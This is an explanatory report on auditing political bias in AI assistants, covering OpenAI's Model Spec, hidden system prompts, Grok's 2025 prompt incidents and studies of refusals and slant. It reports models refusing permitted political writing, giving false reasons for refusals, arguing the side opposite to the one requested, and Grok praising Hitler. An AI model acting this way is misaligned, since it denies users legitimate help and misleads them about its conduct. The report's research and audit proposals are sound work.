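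The October revision also added a section on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to infer what people want. Remembering that somebody likes short answers is harmless. But the answer to "Which candidate suits me?" depends on the user's politics, and it isn't obvious how much the model should rely on a conversation about taxes from six months earlier.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic's approach may well produce good behaviour, but showing that a model lacked a virtue is harder than showing that it broke a rule.

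Developers across the industry disclose less than they did. They averaged 40 points out of 100 in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard by academic researchers, down from 58 the year before. xAI scored 14. Part of the fall comes from new questions and newly added companies. Most of the points concern matters other than political rules, such as training data and computing power, so a low score doesn't show that a company hides those rules.

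### Turning a sentence into a test

"Approach questions objectively" is of little use to an auditor, because people disagree about what is objective. The sentence about inferring a preference is much more useful. It names two situations in which the model should behave the same way and a third in which it may behave differently.

Take the question of whether the American federal minimum wage should go up. The auditor can ask it after four different openings:

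| What the user says | What the rule requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions volunteering for the Democrats, then asks | The same answer as for the Republican volunteer | An answer friendlier to the increase |
| Mentions volunteering for the Republicans, then asks | The same answer as for the Democratic volunteer | An answer less friendly to the increase |
| Asks for the case for raising it | The case for | A refusal, or the case against |
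| Asks for the case against raising it | The case against | A refusal, or the case for |

Judges then score each answer from 0 (argues only against the increase) to 10 (argues only for it). Suppose each volunteer gets 50 answers, averaging 5.6 for the Democrat and 4.9 for the Republican, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gap is 0.7, and its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it, is

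1.5 × √(2 / 50) = 0.3

The true gap probably lies within two standard errors of the measured one, between about 0.1 and 1.3. The model does seem to be adjusting to the user. But if the auditor announced beforehand that only a gap of at least half a point would count as a breach, 50 answers are too few to show whether there was one. It would take about 430 answers per volunteer to narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.9. A real audit would also need many questions, because the model might treat the minimum wage differently from gun control.

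The opening has to reveal the user's politics without asking for anything. Törnberg and Schimmel's introduction, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", would be a poor choice, since OpenAI could argue that it is an explicit request. Timoneda's scripted users fit better, because they revealed their views in small talk. GPT-5.5's answers to them on abortion would break the October rule by a wide margin. But Timoneda tested that model through the API some months before the revision, so someone would have to rerun the test on the current ChatGPT. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI reports that its models showed moderate bias on emotionally charged prompts and stayed close to objective on calmer ones, so a new test should include some angry users.

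The tests in the bottom half of the table check whether the model argues the side the user asked for. The February 2025 Spec also had a rule on this, which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". A report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) includes an experiment suited to testing this, by Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton. They used language models to turn news headlines into opinion questions on 19 issues, then asked GPT and DeepSeek models through the API to write social media posts answering yes to each question and others answering no.

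Neither model refused any request, so counting refusals would have revealed no problem with either. Yet when the researchers asked for a post answering "no", each model wrote one answering "yes" 22 percent of the time. When they asked for "yes", GPT answered "no" 11 percent of the time and DeepSeek 13 percent. GPT resisted requests to argue against free speech, and DeepSeek resisted requests to claim that China is destabilising the Middle East. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, classified which side each post took and may have misread some, especially where the question already contained a negative.

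OpenAI reasonably warns that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so a failed test doesn't prove bad faith. But the published rule still commits OpenAI to calling a shift toward the user's politics a fault, when it could otherwise describe the shift as a feature.

### The rules that stay private

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Critics would want this promise, but they can't check it without reading the system messages, and OpenAI keeps their full text private. The promise also covers only intentional bias. An instruction to rely on "trusted" news outlets could bias answers without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

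The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also says that an assistant should not reveal the text of its system prompt or OpenAI's non-public policies, and should avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service agent who answers questions from a training manual without disclosing the manual. In one example, a system message forbids the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions include that word. The approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that", because "no" would be a lie and "yes" would reveal the instruction.

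If an instruction materially changes an answer, the assistant shouldn't apply it in a way that misleads the user. For example, if a business has told its assistant to use only metric units and a customer asks for a distance in miles, the assistant should mention that it can't answer in miles. This rule doesn't apply if the instruction is explicitly marked as confidential, so an assistant could follow a confidential instruction about a political candidate without any sign of it in the conversation. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's promise about objectivity should rule this out. But other companies build assistants on OpenAI's models and write their own instructions, and users of those assistants depend on what the companies choose to reveal.

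Anthropic, by contrast, publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI started publishing Grok's in 2025. Neither company appears to have had much trouble with customers or competitors as a result.

Developers publish even less about filters. Their usage policies list forbidden activities, such as impersonating a candidate, but leave out the words or scores that trigger a block. Outsiders have to work these out by trial and error, as Romano and Stanusch's teams did when they found that Copilot's refusals depended on whether a question included the word "parliamentary".

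The guidelines for raters may be the most important of the hidden rules. OpenAI published a short excerpt in February 2023 that told raters not to favour any political group, but this instruction leaves most of the hard decisions open. For example, a rater might have to rank two balanced replies about abortion, one that uses "fetus" throughout and one that uses "unborn child". If the guidelines don't cover that choice, the rater will fall back on their own politics. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model would learn to prefer one vocabulary, and readers of the Model Spec could not have predicted which.

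### What happened to Grok in 2025

Grok's instructions caused trouble three times in 2025. In February, users who read the reasoning Grok displayed found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so plainly off the subject. xAI said somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation, in violation of its "core values". It promised to review changes more strictly and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

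In July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted the instruction, and this time outsiders could see the deletion because the published file recorded it. The company later blamed a separate update, live for about 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The published instruction may therefore not have been the main cause.

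All three episodes became public because Grok did something absurd or displayed its instructions by accident. Publishing the prompts is most useful for detecting milder changes. It let the New York Times reporters compare Grok's answers under successive versions of the prompt and find a drift that no single answer would have revealed.

Although xAI, now SpaceXSI, publishes its prompt on GitHub, outsiders can't tell from it what the company changed in training or in its filters, and they can't confirm that the file matches the prompt in use. Because publication is voluntary, the company can also stop or fall behind at any time. If the file hasn't changed for three months, the company may have kept the same instructions or may have neglected to update the file.

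### Asking the assistant instead

Asking the assistant what its rules are occasionally works, as Grok's February slip shows. But models also cite rules that probably don't exist, and the best evidence of this is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta doesn't control, and the Board says Meta had no role in the study, which included a Meta model.

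The Board wanted to know whether models are more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. It chose five places that enforce laws against insulting or criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general.

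The Board used seven prompts for each target. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three asked for a yes or no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to protest, and two asked for content that justified or joked about violence. In March 2026, the Board sent every prompt five times to each of ten models, in English and from an Australian internet address. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response. A language model sorted the responses into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97 percent of a test sample.

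On average, the models refused to write a flyer or poem 14 percent of the time for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. The average combines very different models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
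| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both Gemini models, but one refused nearly a third of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. A company-wide policy against criticising such governments is therefore unlikely to explain the refusals.

The laws themselves may not explain the refusals either. The Board compared only ten places, which it chose by hand. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, largely because of Anthropic's models. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan that the Board requested. The models may have been avoiding subjects described as dangerous in their training text, and China's claim to Taiwan would rank high among those. The Board says it can't determine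 the cause.

The other prompts produced no such gap in refusals. The models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups, and they refused more than 90 percent of the requests involving violence. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments than against the permissive ones. The models seem to have based these opinions on the danger to a protester rather than on sympathy for dictators, although the person asking was in Australia. Risk came up in 57 percent of the explanations for these answers, compared with 12 percent for the permissive places.

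The flyer requests also showed that some of the models' explanations for refusing were false. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising Erdoğan, saying in one refusal that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for flyers criticising Xi Jinping, saying it didn't produce content criticising world leaders, but it wrote every flyer requested against Trump, Charles and the leaders of Chile, Japan and Taiwan.

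A language model explains a refusal the way it writes anything else, by producing text that is likely to follow the preceding text. It doesn't look up the cause in a record. An assistant could plausibly have a general policy against attacking politicians, so citing one sounds plausible even if it didn't cause the refusal.

The Board's phrase "as far as we could tell" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic trained Claude on a real rule against attacking named leaders, and that Claude learned to apply it only where the subject seemed sensitive. Outsiders can't tell a badly learned rule from an invented one. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its rule on political flyers, if it has one.

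Even so, an auditor can use a model's explanation as a claim to test. If Claude says it never criticises any leader, the auditor can ask it to criticise twenty others. The Board's figures wouldn't be a good guide to the result, because Anthropic has since replaced both Claude models in the study. The Board also used the API, switched off the optional filters of the Google and Microsoft cloud services, and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, so the consumer apps may refuse more often.

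### Requests from governments

Government pressure could have caused some of the refusals, so the Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the answers, or to make models produce or withhold particular information or promote or avoid particular opinions. Asare-Kyei (2026), a Board member, describes the requests in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

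Fifteen agencies replied, and none supplied the information:

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| All six in Brazil and the one in Germany | No such information, or no relevant policy |
| Three Indian ministries | No such information, or no relevant policy |
| India's Election Commission | Exempt, because of commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property; refused again on appeal |
| UK Home Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator | No such information, or no relevant policy |
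| London's Metropolitan Police | No relevant policy; would neither confirm nor deny holding the rest |
| UK science and technology department | Too expensive to answer; no reply to a narrower request |
| South Africa's communications department | No formal reply |

Most of these answers may be truthful. An agency that has never asked OpenAI to change an answer has nothing to disclose, so the failed requests are not evidence of secret pressure. The reply from India's Election Commission is the most intriguing, because a trade-secret exemption makes most sense if there is a document to protect. But the commission may have cited every exemption it could, even if it had no such document.

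The companies publish a little more. Anthropic and OpenAI report how many government requests for user data they receive and comply with, and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content. The policy refers to human rights, and OpenAI says it may tell the user concerned unless the law forbids it. Asare-Kyei found almost nothing about what governments requested. A reader can learn how many accounts a government requested data on, but not whether it asked for a change in what ChatGPT says about an election.

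The Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to requests that affect a model's answers, from training to release, and to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has shaped a reply. Meta introduced similar notices for removed posts in 2024, after the Board recommended them. For an AI assistant, a notice is feasible when a filter blocks an answer, because the filter can trigger the notice. It is much harder when training has made the model reluctant to answer. The developer may not know about the reluctance, and a model left to write its own notice might cite a law that doesn't exist.

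Disclosure of requests would also miss any influence that doesn't involve a request. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a study in Nature in which American researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers attributed such differences to training text that governments had influenced, but found no evidence that any government had set out to change what chatbots say.

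### Trade secrets and evasion

Developers have two main reasons to keep rules private. One is that competitors could copy them. This is a weak reason to withhold a behaviour specification, since OpenAI has invited everyone to copy its own, and a competitor gains little from reading that ChatGPT shouldn't take sides on abortion. It is a better reason to withhold guidelines for raters, which can take years of trial and error to write and cover coding, medicine and many other areas where companies compete. But a developer could publish the part on political and moral topics and keep the rest private.

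Trade secrecy is least convincing as a reason to hide a government's request. If a ministry writes to a company asking for different answers about an election, the letter isn't the company's invention, and publishing it wouldn't help a competitor build a better assistant.

The other reason developers withhold rules is to prevent evasion, since someone who knows exactly what triggers a filter can reword a request until it gets through. OpenAI gives a related reason in the 2025 Spec, which is that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information may itself contain that information. This is clearly true for weapons, because a list of the chemical steps a model must not explain would help someone trying to make one. But OpenAI adds that not all policies need to be confidential, and it is hard to think of a rule about tax policy or abortion that would be dangerous to read.

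Some political rules also serve a security purpose. A filter may exist to stop people from producing thousands of fake messages about polling places, and knowing its exact triggers would help them get around it. In such cases the developer can publish the rule but keep the word lists, scores and thresholds private. An auditor can design a test from "The assistant will not write false statements about when or where to vote," and a propagandist would learn nothing from it that they couldn't have guessed. Keeping the details private offers only modest protection, since rewording a question sometimes got it past Copilot's filter.

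A developer that publishes its political rules but withholds its security rules still decides which rules belong in each category. It could hide an embarrassing instruction about a candidate by classifying it as election security. A public register of the withheld rules, listing each one's subject, date and reason for being withheld, would partly address this. Auditors wouldn't learn the rules' contents, but they could see, for example, that a rule about candidates was added three weeks before an election.

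Vetted auditors could then read the withheld rules under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose a filter blocks questions about 40 Democratic politicians and 25 Republicans. An auditor could publish those two numbers without naming anyone on the list, and readers could judge its balance from them. The agreement would have to let the auditor publish such findings without the company's approval. Otherwise, the arrangement would resemble Reddit's programme for researchers. It would also matter who chose the auditor. Conservatives would have little reason to trust an auditor picked by OpenAI, and Musk's critics would say the same of one picked by SpaceXSI.

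Outsiders need some assurance that the assistant actually runs on what its developer publishes. For system prompts, the developer could provide this with little effort by including a hash of the current prompt, a short code that a program computes from the text, in the version record attached to each answer. Anyone could compute the hash of the published prompt and check whether the two match. The developer would have to leave the parts that differ from user to user, such as names and memories, out of the hash. A dishonest company could still attach the wrong hash, so a vetted auditor would occasionally have to compare it with the live system.

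## Finding out what users ask

The slant users encounter depends on what they type, and only the developer has a full record of that. An auditor who knows every rule an assistant follows can still test it with questions unlike those users ask. Timoneda showed how six models respond when someone describes their politics and then asks about abortion, but nobody outside the companies knows how often people do that. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this problem in 2023.

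Even public officials rarely reveal what they ask. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, recounts that the British government released seven of its technology secretary's ChatGPT prompts to New Scientist, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital ministry replied that its minister had not used chatbots in that role, although the minister had told a newspaper about often using them for one or two hours a day. So AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts that officials might use. In one test, the model reversed its verdict on which policy the evidence supported when the prompt named a politician from a different party as the audience. How much this matters depends on how often officials tell chatbots whom they are briefing, which AlgorithmWatch couldn't find out.

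### How the mix of questions changes the result

Suppose an assistant, D, gives slanted answers to 20 percent of charged questions, such as whether to ban abortion, and to 2 percent of neutral ones, such as how a bill becomes law. An auditor asks 500 of each and finds slant in 100 + 10 = 110 answers out of 1,000, or 11 percent. But the even split was the auditor's choice. If a share c of real political questions is charged, the slant users meet is

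c × 20% + (1 − c) × 2%

A second assistant, E, gives slanted answers to 10 percent of charged questions and 5 percent of neutral ones.

| Share of questions that are charged | Slanted answers from D | Slanted answers from E |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| 23% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| 40% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 50% (the auditor's test) | 11.0% | 7.5% |

D looks worse on the test, but if fewer than about 23 percent of real political questions are charged, D's users meet less slant than E's. Without knowing the real mix of questions, the auditor can't tell which assistant is more slanted in ordinary use.

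Auditors who don't know the real mix of questions can publish the rates for charged and neutral questions separately, so that anyone who later learns the mix can calculate the overall rate. But the invented questions within each group also have to resemble real ones. If people who ask about abortion are usually angry, and the auditor asked politely, the 20 percent figure may itself be wrong.

### Four ways to get the records

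*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Washington nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, called the lack of knowledge about what people use AI assistants for the "use case information gap". At the time, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or released meaningful figures on how people used its assistant. Google had just stopped Gemini from answering election questions. People outside Google could not judge whether this protected more users from false information than it deprived of useful information, because they did not know how many users asked Gemini about elections.

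Nicholas proposed three remedies: reports by developers, direct access for researchers and data donations by users. Developers have since begun releasing tables of summary data as well as written findings, and auditors can use the two for different purposes.

| Source | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports by developers | Totals across all users, on topics the developer chooses | Topics the developer leaves out, and often how it counted |
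| Summary data that developers compute from private conversations | How requests divide by topic, place, month and type of answer | The wording of questions, small groups, and combinations the developer didn't compute |
| Secure access for vetted researchers | Almost anything in the records, including what the assistant answered | Whatever the developer's conditions exclude |
| Conversations donated by users | Full conversations, plus the user's politics if they provide them | People who don't volunteer, and whatever volunteers hold back |

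Reports can become marketing, as Nicholas warns, but they also show what a developer can count. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* describes OpenAI's report on health. OpenAI counted nearly two million messages a week about health insurance and more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. Illness is at least as sensitive a subject as politics. A company that can publish those figures can also count questions about candidates or abortion law.

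Summary data has grown the most since 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied 1.58 million ChatGPT messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. OpenAI said its own AI classified the conversations so that human researchers didn't have to read them, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* (2025). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It sorts them by broad topic and by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing, but leaves out company accounts. Anthropic publishes similar tables in its Economic Index, and in July it released a tool that lets anyone ask questions about the data through Claude (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's and Google's public figures don't yet single out politics as Anthropic's do.

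For vetted researchers, Nicholas suggested clean rooms, which are monitored systems where outsiders can run analyses without seeing the raw records. As of 2024, nobody had publicly tried this with chatbot logs. OpenAI has since had a vendor aggregate data on about 130,000 users in a clean room, though for its own research. Alternatively, a developer could run queries for a researcher. An auditor would write the instructions for sorting political questions into charged and neutral, the developer's model would apply them to private conversations, and only the percentages would leave the company.

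The auditor could test the classifier that sorts the conversations by writing a few hundred with known labels and having the developer run it on those too. This would catch errors such as mistaking sarcasm for support, but not whether the developer had left awkward conversations out of the sample. The developer can also refuse all of this, unless a law such as Europe's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to the data.

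Researchers can collect donated conversations without the developer's cooperation. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to donate their chats. Other researchers collected nearly 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared through a service called ShareGPT. Neither group of users is typical, and people who know that researchers will read their questions may avoid political ones. The Princeton participants consented to share ChatGPT's answers from their own accounts, but the researchers had written the questions, so those conversations don't show what users ask.

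A browser extension could collect the questions people ask unprompted, but extensions break whenever a company redesigns its site, and they don't work well on phones. In 2024 ChatGPT let users download their history and share it, but Gemini, Claude and Grok did not.

### How much use is political

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic's summary data. In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, the newsletter Free Systems calculated that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share rose by about 20 percent relative to 22 states that voted later. The overall share was similar in the previous election cycle. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity stayed below 0.5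 percent of use that year, except near the November vote, when it passed 1 percent.

Labelling errors can easily distort a percentage this small. If the classifier wrongly marked one in 200 nonpolitical conversations as political, those mistakes alone would add up to half a percent. The rise in the primary states suggests that some of the labels are correct, since random errors wouldn't follow the election calendar, but we can't tell from it how much of the half percent is genuine.

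Only 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. These labels describe what Claude produced, so the share of users who wanted advice could be much greater than 3 percent. Somebody who asks whom to vote for and gets a neutral account of both candidates would probably count as having received an explanation. Convovo and Zilinsky, who asked models to choose a candidate or party, may therefore have tested a more common request than the 3 percent figure suggests.

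*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports an October Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they were using chatbots to get information about the election. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) gives Pew's breakdown of that group. Seventy-six percent had looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent had checked something they had heard elsewhere, and 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, had wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote.

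A broader question produces a higher estimate. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 percent of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44 percent who sometimes do. Surveys also count people, whereas Anthropic counts conversations, so one person with fifty chats adds as much to its total as fifty people with one each.

None of these figures gives c in the weighting formula. The "politics" category in Anthropic's data includes both heated arguments about immigration and questions about when the polls close. Claude's users may also differ politically from ChatGPT's, so a good estimate for one assistant might not fit the other.

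### The values Claude expresses

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined the values Claude's answers conveyed, rather than only counting topics. The researchers, all at Anthropic, drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A Claude model kept the 308,210 that called for judgment, such as "Should I become a vegetarian?", and removed the rest, such as a question about the capital of France.

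Claude then listed the values expressed in each conversation, meaning any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide the reply. If a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". No person read the conversations. The system left out private details, dropped labels that appeared in only one or a few conversations, and grouped the rest by similarity.

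This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). Others depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

Claude supported the user's values in 42.7 percent of conversations and resisted them in 5.4 percent, counting conversations in which the user expressed none. When users did express values, Claude supported those values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about 8 percent of the time. Claude's strong resistance mostly occurred when users asked for harmful or unethical material. In a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether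 this is sensible responsiveness or sycophancy.

The labels are little help in telling left-wing values from right-wing ones, because "fairness" could describe an argument for higher taxes or for lower ones. The measure of support is more promising. Its instructions to the classifier include political examples: enthusiastically building on a user's left-wing economic values counts as strong support, and raising individual rights with a user who wants more government control counts as mild resistance. Anthropic could use the same measure to test whether Claude supports left-wing users more often than right-wing ones.

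Doing this for each topic would be harder. To protect privacy, the system reports only totals, and by default it can relate only two features of a conversation at a time, such as the user's values and Claude's. To add a third, the researchers had to take a new sample of 1.5 million conversations and divide it by how Claude had responded before analyzing it.

Outsiders can recheck part of this work. Anthropic released the list of values and their frequencies, so anyone can group them differently. The paper also includes the classifier's instructions, which anyone can run on public conversations, and the output for two conversations from WildChat. In one, a user twice presses a chatbot to argue that currency trading breaks Islamic law, and the chatbot twice declines to take a position. Under the instructions, declining to answer at any point counts as strong resistance, but the classifier labelled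 this conversation "neutral acknowledgment". A single case can't establish an error rate, but a reader could catch this error only because the text was public.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the labels on the 308,210 conversations behind the results. Anthropic's own check used 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and its reviewers accepted the labels for Claude's values 98.8 percent of the time. The reviewers were shown the model's labels, which makes agreement easier than if they had chosen labels independently. They also noticed that the classifier often recorded strong support when a user had only asked for persuasive writing, such as a social media post. In a political audit, that error would count Claude's help with a campaign volunteer's routine request as an endorsement.

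### How far the privacy objection goes

Developers' main reason for withholding conversations is their users' privacy, which is a good reason not to release raw transcripts. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten people it surveyed use chatbots for emotional support. Nicholas notes that the logs also contain medical questions, sexual conversations and employers' confidential data. A question about abortion law may come from someone deciding whether to have an abortion. If people feared that strangers might read such questions, some would stop asking them.

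Removing names from chats isn't enough to protect users' privacy. If a nurse in a town of 3,000 mentioned a disabled son in a chat about the school board election, the neighbours would know who wrote it. Developers also have to keep their promises to users. In 2024 Nicholas found that the privacy policies of five leading assistants allowed the companies to monitor use and study it themselves. Accepting those terms does not mean agreeing to let a university read the transcripts.

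The objection is much weaker when applied to totals. If half a percent of conversations are political, a sample of 700,000 would include about 3,500 political ones. If 40 percent of those were charged, the estimate of that share would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. That would put the slant D's users encounter between 8.9 and 9.5 percent, without any outsider reading the conversations. OpenAI has estimated how often bias appears in its live traffic, so it has the means to make such a count.

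Totals protect people by leaving out small groups, but that also limits what researchers can learn. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May 2026, but three had too few political conversations for Anthropic to report. Totals could also leave out conversations about a mayoral race or in a minority language, and an assistant's slant in those conversations might go unnoticed.

Consent addresses a different part of the objection, since people may share their own conversations. Companies have not always accepted this. Volunteers used a browser extension, the NYU Ad Observer, to send researchers the political adverts they saw on Facebook. Facebook shut the project down in 2021, citing its terms and a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the order did not forbid the project and criticised Facebook for using the order as a pretext. Still, volunteers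 can't consent for a friend whose abortion they discussed with ChatGPT, so they need a way to remove passages before sending their conversations.

Developers could also link consenting users' survey answers to their conversations and release only group averages. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of up to 20 sessions per user to study how people feel about AI at work. If a similar survey asked willing users which party they support, Anthropic could report whether Claude treats Democrats and Republicans differently in real use.

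Companies worry about competitors as well as privacy. Nicholas cites researchers at Berkeley who trained a model on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for $300 and reported that it reached about 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge. That gives companies a reason to guard the full text of answers, but a competitor could do very little with a statistic such as the percentage of questions about immigration.

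Auditors need realistic questions as well as percentages, and developers already write such questions for their own tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* describes 600 test prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. A developer could publish a similar set on political topics, reworded so that no prompt matches a real person's message, and state how common each kind is. Auditors would have to trust those frequencies, but comparing the set with donated conversations would give them some chance of noticing if it was badly wrong.

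## Checking the developer's own bias tests and tracing causes

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias, using questions like those they expect from users. Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what Fortune (2025) called "so-called 'woke AI'". A company under such pressure benefits from a good score, so an auditor has reason to check how each company produced its results.

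### OpenAI's five hundred questions

OpenAI took 100 topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes, such as those over gender roles and parenting. For each topic it wrote five questions: a neutral one, plus a mildly slanted one and an angry one from each side. The neutral question on the Mexican border covers security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The angry conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", and the angry liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization".

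An OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded each answer for five faults. An answer loses marks if it belittles the user's view (for example, by putting the user's words in scare quotes), amplifies the user's slant, or states a political opinion as the model's own. It also loses marks if it covers one side more fully without being asked to, or refuses a political question without good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. These numbers are hard to interpret because a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that one answer in ten is biased, and even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

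The angry liberal questions pulled the models furthest from objectivity. This may be due to the models, but it may also be due to the questions, because the liberal and conservative versions don't mirror each other. On family life, the angry liberal question accuses conservatives of using "family values" to strip women of their rights, while the angry conservative question asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. An auditor could have people from both parties rate how loaded each question is, then compare the models' answers to equally loaded questions. But OpenAI published only a few sample questions and shortened the grader's instructions to a list of the five faults, so outsiders can build a similar test but can't rerun the original.

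OpenAI chose the test's topics, standard of objectivity and judge. It left out web search and concentrated on American English. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, Edwards (2025) argued that the test doesn't match OpenAI's talk of objectivity. The test's list of faults supports this criticism because it omits factual errors. A model could make a false claim about crime rates in a calm, balanced tone and still score well.

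### Less than 0.01 percent of what?

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations. It estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias.

"All responses" includes recipes, homework and computer code. Suppose that half a percent of ChatGPT's responses are political, which is roughly the share of American conversations with Claude that concern politics. Then 0.01 percent of all responses is

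0.01 / 0.5 = 2 percent

of the political ones. One biased answer in fifty is a good deal less reassuring than one in ten thousand, though the two figures would describe the same conversations. In a billion responses, either would allow for up to 100,000 biased ones.

The estimate also depends on where OpenAI drew the line between biased and acceptable answers. Its scale has no obvious cut-off, and OpenAI hasn't published the one it used or the size of its sample. Even if the grader had found no biased answers, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 responses to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.01 percent. If the grader missed half of the biased answers, the true rate would be twice the estimate.

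The estimate may well be right, but nobody outside OpenAI has the conversations, the cut-off or the full grading instructions, so an auditor should report it only as OpenAI's claim. OpenAI could make the claim much easier to judge, without exposing any user's conversation, by publishing four numbers: how many responses it sampled, how many were political, the cut-off, and how many exceeded it.

### Anthropic's paired requests

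Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a different design, in which a model gets two requests for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as help with Democratic and then Republican healthcare policies. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. It mainly assessed whether the two answers in a pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores poorly. The grader also recorded whether an answer acknowledged the other side's arguments and whether the model refused.

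| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with its system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
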